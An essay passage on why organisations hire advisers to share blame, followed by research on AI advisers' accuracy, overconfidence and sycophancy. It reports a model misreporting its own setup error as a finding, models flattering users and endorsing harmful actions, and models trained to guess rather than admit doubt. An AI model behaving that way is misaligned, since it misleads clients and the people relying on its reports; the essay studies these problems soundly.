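Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by proposing that people blame whoever did most to raise the chance of the bad outcome. This rule accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a rule based on how unkind each player's choice was and 21% for one based on how unequal the outcome was. Most people expected delegates to be about as fair as choosers, so delegating hardly seemed to raise the chance of an unfair split.

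If boards think the same way, a manager gets good protection from any adviser the board expected to be at least as reliable as the manager. Hiring an adviser with a bad reputation would look like a cause of the failure. So the protection depends on the adviser's reputation beforehand, which may have little to do with accuracy.

An intermediary can reduce blame even without having a choice. In an experiment in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), one player could keep $10 instead of sharing it with a poorer player, or take the $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing to share. The poorer player got nothing either way, but an onlooker who could punish the first player punished less when the money came through the intermediary.

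These games differ greatly from a company. The Zurich delegates made the decision themselves, while an adviser only recommends one. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that consultants can still absorb blame, because unpopular decisions often follow directly from their advice, but the experiment didn't test this. The receivers were also punishing unfairness, whereas a manager whose payroll system fails has to answer for bad judgement. A board, unlike an anonymous student, can also ask why the manager chose that adviser and can read the emails between them.

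Real managers also have options that the students lacked. They can choose an adviser with a good reputation, keep a record of the recommendation, and pay someone else to make unpopular decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher quote an advertisement from the McShane Group, which supplied temporary executives to troubled companies. The company suggested that an interim executive could push through such decisions and leave, so that the permanent boss would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

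### Someone to blame in the treasurer's office

Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) make the best-known argument that real organisations hire advisers as protection from blame, in *The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry*. They studied company pension plans that promised workers a fixed pension. The company gained if the investments did well and had to make up any shortfall. The company was the client, but employees in its treasurer's office made the decisions, and they had their own jobs to protect.

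Lakonishok and colleagues argued that these officials had two reasons to avoid an index fund. It would leave them with little to do and nobody to fire. If they hired outside managers to pick shares, they could replace one who did badly and promise that the next would do better. They could also hire a consultant to choose the managers. The researchers argued that giving outsiders more discretion leaves the office with "an extra layer of people to blame". A second layer reduces the blame further. For example, if each layer left the treasurer with 60% of the remaining blame, two would leave 36%.

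From 1983 to 1989, the shares held by 769 pension funds returned an average of 17.7% a year before fees, while the S&P 500 index of large U.S. companies returned 19.0%. Funds that had done well over three years tended to stay ahead of other funds over the next three, so hiring managers with good records made some sense. But Lakonishok and colleagues did not find that clients could use those records to beat the index after fees. The researchers doubted that the industry could survive in its existing form, and by 1990 the 200 largest plans had 14% of their assets in index funds.

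These returns don't show why treasurers hired the fund managers. Oliver Hart, an economist whose comments appeared with the paper, thought the treasurer's office was only part of the problem. Shareholders are scattered, and senior managers may gain little personally from better pension returns, so nobody with power has much reason to complain. Hart also noted that if all the fund managers followed similar strategies, the study had only seven independent observations, one for each year.

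Another commenter, George Perry, noted that seven years was a short and possibly unusual period. By his figures, mutual funds also trailed the index, returning 18.4% a year over the same period. Individuals choose those funds with their own money, without a treasurer's office in between, so the search for someone to blame can explain at most part of the pension funds' shortfall. Perry, whose wife had managed pension money, thought the managers' constant contact with clients had some value. A trusted manager might have talked a client out of selling everything after the 1987 crash.

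Jones and Martinez's *Institutional Investor Expectations, Manager Performance, and Fund Flows* offers more direct evidence. It uses surveys from 1999 to 2011 in which pension funds, endowments and foundations said how well they expected their fund managers to perform. Together, these clients owned about half of all institutionally held U.S. shares. If clients favour managers with good past returns because they expect those returns to continue, then past returns should not help predict where the money goes once we account for clients' expectations.

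Clients' expectations of how managers would perform had little or no effect on where the money went. Past returns and consultants' recommendations had a large effect, even after accounting for their influence on those expectations. Jones and Martinez conclude that officials picked the managers who would be easiest to defend to their superiors, and possibly to a court. Neither past returns nor clients' expectations reliably predicted how the managers would perform.

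This fits the blame argument well, but there are less cynical explanations. Clients rated only managers they had already hired, so the survey doesn't measure what new clients expected when they moved their money. A committee that believed the consultant may also have outvoted the person who filled in the survey. An official who thinks the consultant knows better might sensibly follow the consultant's opinion instead of their own.

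### Why it is safer to be wrong with everyone else

Officials can also protect themselves from blame by doing what other officials do. Lakonishok and colleagues thought this was why most large pension plans spread their money across managers with different styles. A treasurer who left out small-company stocks, for example, would have to explain that choice if those stocks had a good year.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) explained why it can be rational for a manager who wants to look able to copy others, even if that means ignoring useful information. Their argument depends on able managers making the same mistakes. Suppose half of all managers are skilled. The skilled managers all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while the others' judgments are no better than a coin toss. Two managers, Ana and Ben, have to say whether a project will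 succeed, and its chances look even beforehand. If both say what they really think, a board that later sees the result should judge Ben as follows.

| Result | Chance that Ben is skilled |
|---|---|
| Both were right | 65% |
| Only Ben was right | 53% |
| Both were wrong | 46% |
| Only Ben was wrong | 13% |

If only Ben is wrong, he probably isn't skilled, but if the other manager is wrong too, the same evidence may have misled two skilled managers. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sums up this mechanism as "share the blame".

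Now suppose Ana speaks first and Ben privately disagrees. Each is equally likely to be right. If Ben says what he thinks, the board will on average think there is a 33% chance that he is skilled. If he copies Ana, that rises to about 56%. So he copies her, and the client never hears that he had evidence against her view. A clever board may realise that Ben always agrees with Ana and learn nothing from his agreement, but that leaves his rating at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

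Scharfstein and Stein thought that shared mistakes were essential to this result. In a comment with the same title as their paper, *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers will copy each other even if their mistakes are unrelated, except in special cases such as a project that initially seems exactly as likely to succeed as to fail. Suppose a project starts with a 55% chance of success. Ana's evidence favours it, so she invests. Ben's evidence against it is just as strong, so the two cancel out and the chance is still 55%. Ben wants to be right, so he invests too. But if success earns the client $1 million and failure loses it $2 million, Ben's investment loses the client $350,000 on average.

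These models don't measure how often managers behave like Ben, but they suggest why a decision-maker might prefer a popular adviser to a good one. Andonov and colleagues found that pension funds that share a consultant aim for similar mixes of assets. An official who hires the most popular consultant will therefore tend to have bad years when other funds do, and can point to them in defense. With an unknown firm, the official may have fewer bad years, but more of them will be years when other funds did better.

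### How the law favours taking advice

Courts and regulators can also make it risky to decide without an adviser. The famous American example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a Delaware Supreme Court case about the sale of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, proposed a price of $55 a share to a buyer, or about $690 million in total, when the shares were trading at about $38. He had arrived at $55 by working out how much debt the company's cash flow could repay, not what the company was worth.

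He then called a board meeting with a day's notice, without telling most of the directors what it was about. They listened to him for 20 minutes, saw no documents about the sale, and approved it after about two hours. That evening, at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, Van Gorkom signed the agreement, which neither he nor any other director had read.

The court held the directors liable for gross negligence in how they made the decision, even though they were experienced, nobody accused them of fraud, and the price was about 45% above the market. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or from suitable experts, but these directors had no proper report to rely on. The court also said that this protection covers "good faith, not blind, reliance".

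The judges said explicitly that a board does not have to commission an outside valuation or a fairness opinion, which is a letter from an investment bank stating that a price is financially fair to shareholders. After the ruling, boards selling large American companies routinely bought fairness opinions anyway, because the company pays for the letter, while the directors would have to pay the damages. Trans Union had about 12.5 million shares, so if a court had valued each one at a dollar more than the buyer paid, the directors could have owed up to $12.5 million.

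A fairness opinion would not necessarily have got Trans Union's shareholders a better price. The company's finance chief told the board that $55 was at the bottom of the range of fair prices. A bank that agreed could have written the opinion, which would probably have protected the directors from liability while the shareholders still received $55.

The legal danger is now much smaller than the case suggests. According to OpenCasebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the case is the only one in which Delaware courts have made directors with no personal interest in a decision pay damages for carelessness. After the ruling, the price of directors' liability insurance rose sharply, and Delaware's legislature soon allowed companies to exempt their directors from such damages, which is now standard. Even without an exemption, a court today would be unlikely to hold the same directors liable. So if boards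 still buy fairness opinions, fear of paying such damages can't be the main reason. They may want to reassure shareholders or avoid being the only board without an opinion.

British pension trustees have less choice about taking advice. The *Pensions Act 1995*, as first passed, required them to get written advice from someone they reasonably believed to be qualified before setting out their investment principles. Part I of the Act as it now stands, *Occupational pensions*, also requires them to "obtain and consider proper advice" before making most investments. Northern Ireland's parallel law, *The Pensions (Northern Ireland) Order 1995*, requires the advice to be in writing, and trustees who don't take reasonable steps to get it can face a penalty.

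In practice, taking advice usually means hiring investment consultants, as Cookson and colleagues point out. Even pension funds with their own experts tend to use them, because consultants cover so many investments. The rule guarantees consultants some business however good they are, since trustees must believe that an adviser is qualified but don't have to check whether the adviser's past recommendations did any good. Trustees must still decide how to invest, at least at a strategic level, according to the Pensions Regulator's *DB investment governance*.

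### What the protection is good for

There is a good case for rules like these. In Trans Union, the court thought a few reasonable questions would have shown the directors where the $55 price came from, and a rule that makes boards consult someone gives that person a reason to ask. Suppose one board in ten would otherwise sell its company for $20 million too little, and advice prevents half of those mistakes. Advice is then worth an average of $1 million per sale, even though nine boards in ten learn nothing from it. Pension trustees may benefit in the same way, since many are not professional investors. A consultant who picks funds badly can still stop them from putting half the money into one company.

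An adviser's opinion is a useful check only if the adviser is willing to say no. Directors who want a letter to show a judge have little reason to hire a bank that might refuse to write it.

Sharing blame can also help the client by making managers less timid. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of earning the company $10 million and a 40% chance of losing it $5 million, so that it earns $4 million on average. The manager personally gains 5 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it fails, for an expected result of 3 − 4 = −1, and so rejects the plan. If an adviser takes half the blame, the manager loses only 5 if the plan fails. The expected result becomes 3 − 2 = +1, and the manager approves the plan.

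Too much protection can instead lead managers to approve bad plans. A plan with a 40% chance of earning $5 million and a 60% chance of losing $10 million loses $4 million on average. A manager who gets full credit for gains and half the blame for losses still rejects it, because the expected credit is $2 million and the expected blame is $3 million. But if the manager bears only 31% of the blame, as the choosers in Zurich did, the expected blame falls to $1.86 million and the manager goes ahead.

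## How accurate AI advisers are and how confident they sound

The best AI advisers now forecast public events about as well as professional forecasters, but on work that needs more judgment, they often do worse than a competent employee. The motives described in the last four sections can keep poor advice in demand, so they matter more for that work than for forecasting. Whether clients notice the difference in quality depends partly on how confident AI advisers sound, and the way developers train and test them tends to make them sound too confident.

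### Forecasts that match the professionals'

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus and open to both people and AI systems (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that the best language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could not compete with the best human forecasters.

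The winner of a contest with many entrants is usually lucky as well as good, so comparing teams is more informative. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that big more than nine times in ten. However, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the teams may still differ in skill. The bots had trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, by 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

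It also matters which bot a client uses. When Wilson ranked the forecasters individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. So a client who combined all the bots because they couldn't tell good ones from bad would have been about as far behind the professionals as the best bots were in 2024.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its ForecastBench benchmark.

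Metaculus grades the probabilities that forecasters give, so a badly overconfident bot would not stay near the top. AI systems can therefore be reasonably well calibrated when their builders have a reason to make them so. But as Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), an AI forecaster is usually a leading model inside a program that takes it through a long research process, which makes it slower and more expensive. A manager who types a question into an ordinary chatbot is not using one of these systems.

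Some sellers make more spectacular claims. One start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. At fair odds, a bettor with no skill has at most a 35 in 2,000,000 chance of doing that, or about 1 in 57,000. The result would be strong evidence of skill if a few dozen people had tried, but weak evidence if hundreds of thousands had, because a few of them could succeed by luck. Alexander believes the founders, partly because forecasters had long expected AI to overtake people at about this time.

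The questions in these contests are settled quickly and clearly, so they are the kind on which clients can most easily judge advice. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Developers can also use the answers to improve their systems, which is much harder with advice on whether to merge two departments.

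### Where the advice still falls short

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested leading models on the work its own staff do, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that the newer models averaged 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 82% (Claude Fable 5.2), but none of the six models tested met the standard on any task drawn from Epoch's own work.

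If the two sets of scores are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points in less than a month, so the shortfall may not last. Epoch's average also leaves out a basic chart-making task, which the researchers removed because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

A client may get less than 65% of the value from work that scores 65%, because somebody still has to find the faults, and some are hard to see. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models, and a client who read only the conclusions would not have known that a setup error caused them. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so it is risky to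 ask a model whether its own advice is good.

The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgment. Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, had early access to Fable 5.2 and judged it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But Mollick writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. They are probably also harder for a client to catch, because a client without expertise can check whether a quotation is invented but would not notice that a plausible plan ignores the main problem.

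AI advice on shares has been much worse than the forecasting contests suggest. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked language models to forecast short-term returns from past ones. The models forecast that trends would continue, although shares that have just risen tend to give back some of the gain. Their forecasts were too optimistic and also overconfident, with ranges that were too narrow. The models could explain these biases when asked, according to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), and better prompts reduced the extrapolation only modestly.

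Spain's securities regulator published a similar warning in March 2026. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with three styles of prompt and found recurring reasoning failures, including financial misconceptions and reliance on outdated information. Another founder told Alexander that his company's AI was beating the stock market by 25%. Both the study's findings and the founder's claim could be true, because the researchers tested older, general-purpose models and the company built its system for investing. Alexander acknowledges that the founder's figure could also be luck, and clients find it as hard to check as the claims of human investment consultants.

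### Why tests reward guessing

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as smoothly as facts, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this to the two main stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model has to memorise it and may fail to if the date appeared only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will invent an answer for at least about a fifth of the birthdays.

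In the second stage, developers refine the model and could train it to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers checked gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

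They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and penalising wrong answers to match. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose chance of being right is p should then answer only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70% confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should respond "I don't know."

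The penalty for wrong answers can change which model looks better. Suppose two models with the same knowledge take a 100-question test. Each has a 95% chance of getting each of 60 questions right and a 30% chance on each of the other 40. One model answers everything and, on average, gets 69 right and 31 wrong. The other declines the 40 hard questions and, on average, gets 57 right and 3 wrong.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Score of the model that always answers | Score of the model that declines the hard questions |
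|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69 | 57 |
| 50% | 1 | 38 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | −24 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | −210 | 30 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that always answers scores 12 points higher than the other model, although it makes ten times as many mistakes. A developer who wanted to top the ranking would therefore train the other model to guess.

Some school exams already work like this, and Kalai and colleagues want the main AI tests to adopt the rule, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the main ones still reward guessing. Their survey of tests dates from September 2025, so it doesn't show how today's leading tests treat "I don't know". But the problem seems to have lasted. In May, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reported that most frontier models still rarely decline to answer. In November, *Large Language Model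 Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) still argued that developers should make calibration a primary target when they test and train models. It adds that the usual measures miss a lot when a model works as an agent and has to keep deciding whether to act, check its work or ask for help.

Guessing is only part of the problem. On a multiple-choice test that marks only the letter, a model that answers "C, but I'm only 30% sure" gets the same mark as one that answers "C". The test rewards guessing, but that doesn't explain why a model would leave out its doubt. One possible explanation is that people prefer answers that don't express doubt.

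### What a model knows about its own mistakes

Penalties for wrong answers can stop a model from bluffing, but only if its confidence is lower when it is guessing. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a client can't tell which quarter of its answers to ignore. If the model had to be at least 80% confident to answer, it would have to decline every question.

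Researchers also measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The score is how often the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that is always more confident in the right answer scores 100%, and chance is 50%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* finds that scores on realistic factual questions cluster between 70% and 85%. Many of these scores come from older models, so the best current models may do better.

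Scores in that range are useful, but an honest model would still have to either give many wrong answers or withhold many correct ones. The paper gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5%, it would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it would lose at least 38 correct answers to remove nearly all of the 25 wrong ones. Some clients would accept that loss, such as a hospital checking drug doses. A manager who wants ideas for a marketing campaign probably wouldn't, and a developer that serves both has a commercial reason to let the model answer.

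### Training that rewards pleasing answers

Developers also train models on people's approval. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This teaches the model to be helpful and polite. If people prefer answers that tell them what they want to hear, it also teaches the model sycophancy, the tendency to give such answers.

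Training can greatly amplify a slight preference. If people choose a flattering answer over a blunt one 55% of the time, and the developer trains the model to give whichever answer is more likely to be chosen, the model will flatter almost every time, not 55% of the time. The same applies to confidence. If people mistake a confident answer for a better one, as they often do with human advisers, training on their approval will remove expressions of doubt from the model's answers, even when that doubt is justified.

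Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how sycophantic 11 leading models were when people asked for personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models disagreed in 51% of cases. This test is somewhat unfair to the models, because it included only posts that readers had condemned, so any disagreement with the readers counted as leniency. But the models also endorsed the user's action in 47% of responses to statements about potentially harmful behaviour, such as deception.

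The same researchers ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. So users preferred the adviser that misled them more, and a developer who trained on their ratings would make the next version more sycophantic.

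Nobody in these experiments was running a company, but an executive with a business plan, like someone who has quarrelled with a friend, may never find out whether the advice was right. A chief executive who wants to close a division and a manager who wants to save it could each describe the situation to the same model and come away more certain than before. A firm that pays for an AI adviser has more to lose from flattery than someone who wants to feel better about an argument, so it has more reason to ask for blunt advice, though its managers might not enjoy getting it. Developers could measure how often a model endorses a bad plan, but it is much easier to measure how often users come back.

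### What users can tell from an answer

A model's confidence is useful to a client only if the client can see it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether 301 people in the United States could tell how confident a model was. The researchers gave three models exam and trivia questions and measured each model's confidence in its answers from its internal probabilities. Participants saw only the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

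The models were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. For participants the figure was 59% to 60%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. On the exam questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the answers were right. So the models' confidence contained useful information about their reliability that their normal explanations didn't convey.

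In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Longer ones made people trust the answer more but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" made people trust the answer less. The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, to estimate what would happen if a model always hedged when it was unsure. In those cases, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

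The warning did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, even when they knew it might be wrong. A client who can get a second opinion or delay the decision would benefit more from the warning.

The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are much less capable than today's models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but I doubt people have become better at spotting those that remain, since they now come with more fluent explanations.

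We don't yet know whether users would reward a model for expressing uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues asked whether people believed a model's answer, not whether they would use the model again. Gaertig and Simmons found that people think less of a human adviser who says "I'm not sure" but don't mind a range or a probability. If people treat AI advisers the same way, a developer could make a model honest about its uncertainty at little commercial cost by adding "about 60%" to an answer that now comes with no confidence level. A rival whose model claims 90% would still have an advantage until clients checked how often its answers were right.

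### Executives and small firms that took AI's advice

Two experiments tested AI advice on people who run businesses. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, describes the first. About 300 managers and executives saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and forecast what the price would be in a month. Some then discussed the forecast in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT on their own. Everyone then forecast the price again.

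In Çelebi's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025), executives who used ChatGPT raised their price forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to each other lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, and the discussion groups' forecasts had improved. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

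The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds, because all 300 executives forecast the same share over the same month, so their forecasts were tested against a single outcome. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the ChatGPT users' forecasts would have been more accurate than their colleagues'. The shift towards optimism is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the price did later, and it fits the tendency to extrapolate that Chen and colleagues found. But the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, and decimals are a rough measure of confidence. A better experiment would have executives forecast ranges for many shares over many months.

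The second experiment measured outcomes at 640 small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to internet shops (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). A random half of the owners got a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, a model from March 2023, and the other half got a standard business guide. The owners made their own decisions and kept their own profits, so they had no board to persuade and little need for someone to blame.

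On average, the AI adviser made no clear difference to revenue and profit. Performance rose by about 15% among firms that had been doing better than the median and fell by 8% to 10% among the rest. The gain could be due to chance, but the evidence for the loss is stronger. The researchers had planned to compare firms by performance, by the owner's sex and by earlier use of ChatGPT, and only performance mattered. Making three comparisons increases the risk of a chance finding, but the difference between strong and weak firms would just about remain statistically significant after a correction for that.

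In their 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. In a later version, they concluded that the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they followed and how. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, the weaker owners tended to adopt generic tips, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which often reduced revenue or raised costs. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues say these owners lacked the judgment to filter out bad advice.

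The adviser's design may have made this worse. The researchers instructed it to answer each question with three to five suggestions, so every owner had to choose among them. Suppose four of five suggestions would help a firm a little and the fifth would hurt it a lot. Owners who don't know the business well enough to skip the fifth may pick it because it is the easiest to carry out. The adviser might have done less damage if it had asked about the firm first or marked its least certain suggestion.

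A current model would probably give these owners better advice than GPT-4 did, so the trial is poor evidence about how much AI would help or hurt them today. More recent research on small firms looks at how many are started. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after the release of ChatGPT, areas with high exposure to AI gained about eight more new small firms per quarter than other areas, and suggests that AI lets founders do without some staff. That may well be right, but an AI adviser that told every would-be founder their idea was excellent would also increase the number of new firms. Telling the two explanations apart would take several years of data on which firms survived.

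## Whether AI can supply legitimacy and absorb blame

A poor human adviser can keep clients by making their decisions look proper and by taking the blame when those decisions fail. An AI adviser working alone is probably worse at both than a famous consulting firm, though experiments on blame have had conflicting results. But consulting firms now use AI in their reports, and their clients still get the firm's name and somebody to blame. When such reports contained embarrassing errors, clients have so far recovered little of their money, and the Australian government appears to have kept hiring the firm responsible.

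### Whether an AI's approval persuades anyone

Qin and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and found that people preferred AI to a human only when they thought AI was more capable and didn't think the task called for attention to individual circumstances. A board might therefore welcome an AI's estimate of next year's sales but not its list of departments to close. That makes an AI adviser less likely to supply legitimacy, because managers seldom need an outsider's backing for a sales estimate.

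Most studies of this kind measure whether people would use AI themselves, but legitimacy depends on people who have to live with somebody else's decision. Starke and Lünich (2020) came closer to measuring that in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, an experiment in which 572 people judged different ways of making EU policy. Participants tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. When AI and politicians decided together, participants rated the process and its results about as highly as when politicians decided without AI. Involving AI therefore did little harm, but it didn't provide the added legitimacy that a decision-maker would be paying for.

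AI may reduce the legitimacy of decisions about staff. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) found that people considered personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them, partly because they thought it left out whatever it could not quantify.

Older experiments on plain estimates are more favourable to machines. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people moved their estimates further towards the same advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. If company directors resemble them, an AI's opinion will impress the public more than the board. But in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when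 they had also seen it outperform a person. Most participants in these studies had never used a chatbot, so attitudes may well have changed since.

Shareholder voting provides a case of AI replacing advisers who supplied legitimacy. Asset managers vote on resolutions at thousands of company meetings, and many pay proxy advisers, mainly ISS and Glass Lewis, to recommend how. An asset manager that follows an outsider's recommendation can show that it wasn't voting to please a company whose business it wants. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm would stop using proxy advisers for its U.S. votes and instead use an in-house AI system, Proxy IQ, to analyse data from more than 3,000 meetings.

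JPMorgan's switch is weak evidence that an AI's approval carries weight with anyone. The company is relying on its own name and will have to answer for its votes itself. Proxy advisers had also become a political liability. President Trump had signed an order against them the month before, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had criticised them for years. In the decision-maker's sum, L for a proxy adviser may have fallen below zero, in which case an asset manager would gain by dropping the adviser whatever replaced it. A small pension fund without a famous name might still want to rely on an outside adviser's name.

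An AI's endorsement is also too easy to get. In the earlier example, half of all plans were good, and a board that needed to be 75% sure of one could rely on a firm that endorsed every good plan and only 20% of bad ones. Suppose an AI adviser is just as strict, but the chief executive can reword the question and try five times. If the answers are independent, a bad plan gets at least one endorsement with a probability of

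1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A board that knows this should estimate a 60% chance that an endorsed plan is good (0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67)) and reject it. In practice the AI's answers would be partly alike, which makes asking repeatedly less useful, but sycophancy makes it more useful. The board could avoid the problem by questioning the AI directly. Managers who oppose the plan could also question the AI and might well get a persuasive case against the plan, whereas few of them could afford to hire a rival consulting firm.

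### Who takes the blame when a machine is involved

In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, delegating to a die shifted much less blame than delegating to a person. If people treat an AI adviser like a die, it will give clients little protection from blame. But *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers escaped punishment for harm to others more easily when they had delegated to a machine than when they had delegated to a person. The results may differ because a machine, unlike a die, can be good at a task, so delegating to one can look responsible.

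Other experiments suggest that managers would find it harder to shift blame to an AI. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about fatal accidents in cars with shared human and machine control. When only one of them had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. When both had, people blamed the machine less. A manager who approves an AI's bad recommendation is in much the same position as the human driver in the second case, since the AI made the first mistake and the manager failed to catch it.

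A manager may also overestimate how far blaming an AI will protect them from other people's blame. In *Responsibility Gaps and Self-Interest Bias*, Dong and Bocian (2024) found that people held AI responsible for their own misdeeds more readily than for other people's. If this applies to managers, "the AI recommended it" will sound more convincing to the manager than to the board. The excuse may not comfort the manager much either. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2019), Kirchkamp and Strobel found no difference in how responsible or guilty people felt when they divided money together with a computer rather than with another person.

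All these experiments concern machines that act or decide. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) comes closer to studying advice. About 2,000 American adults acted as jurors in a case where a doctor received advice from an AI system and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard treatment, jurors were more lenient towards a doctor who followed the advice than towards one who didn't. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. An AI adviser may therefore protect managers from blame best when it recommends what everyone else is doing, which would strengthen the herding described earlier.

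AI can also help people avoid blaming themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die roll they reported, so lying could earn them more. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves. Among those who had a machine report for them, about 75% were honest when they had to give it explicit rules. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they just had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get the lie they wanted without asking for it.

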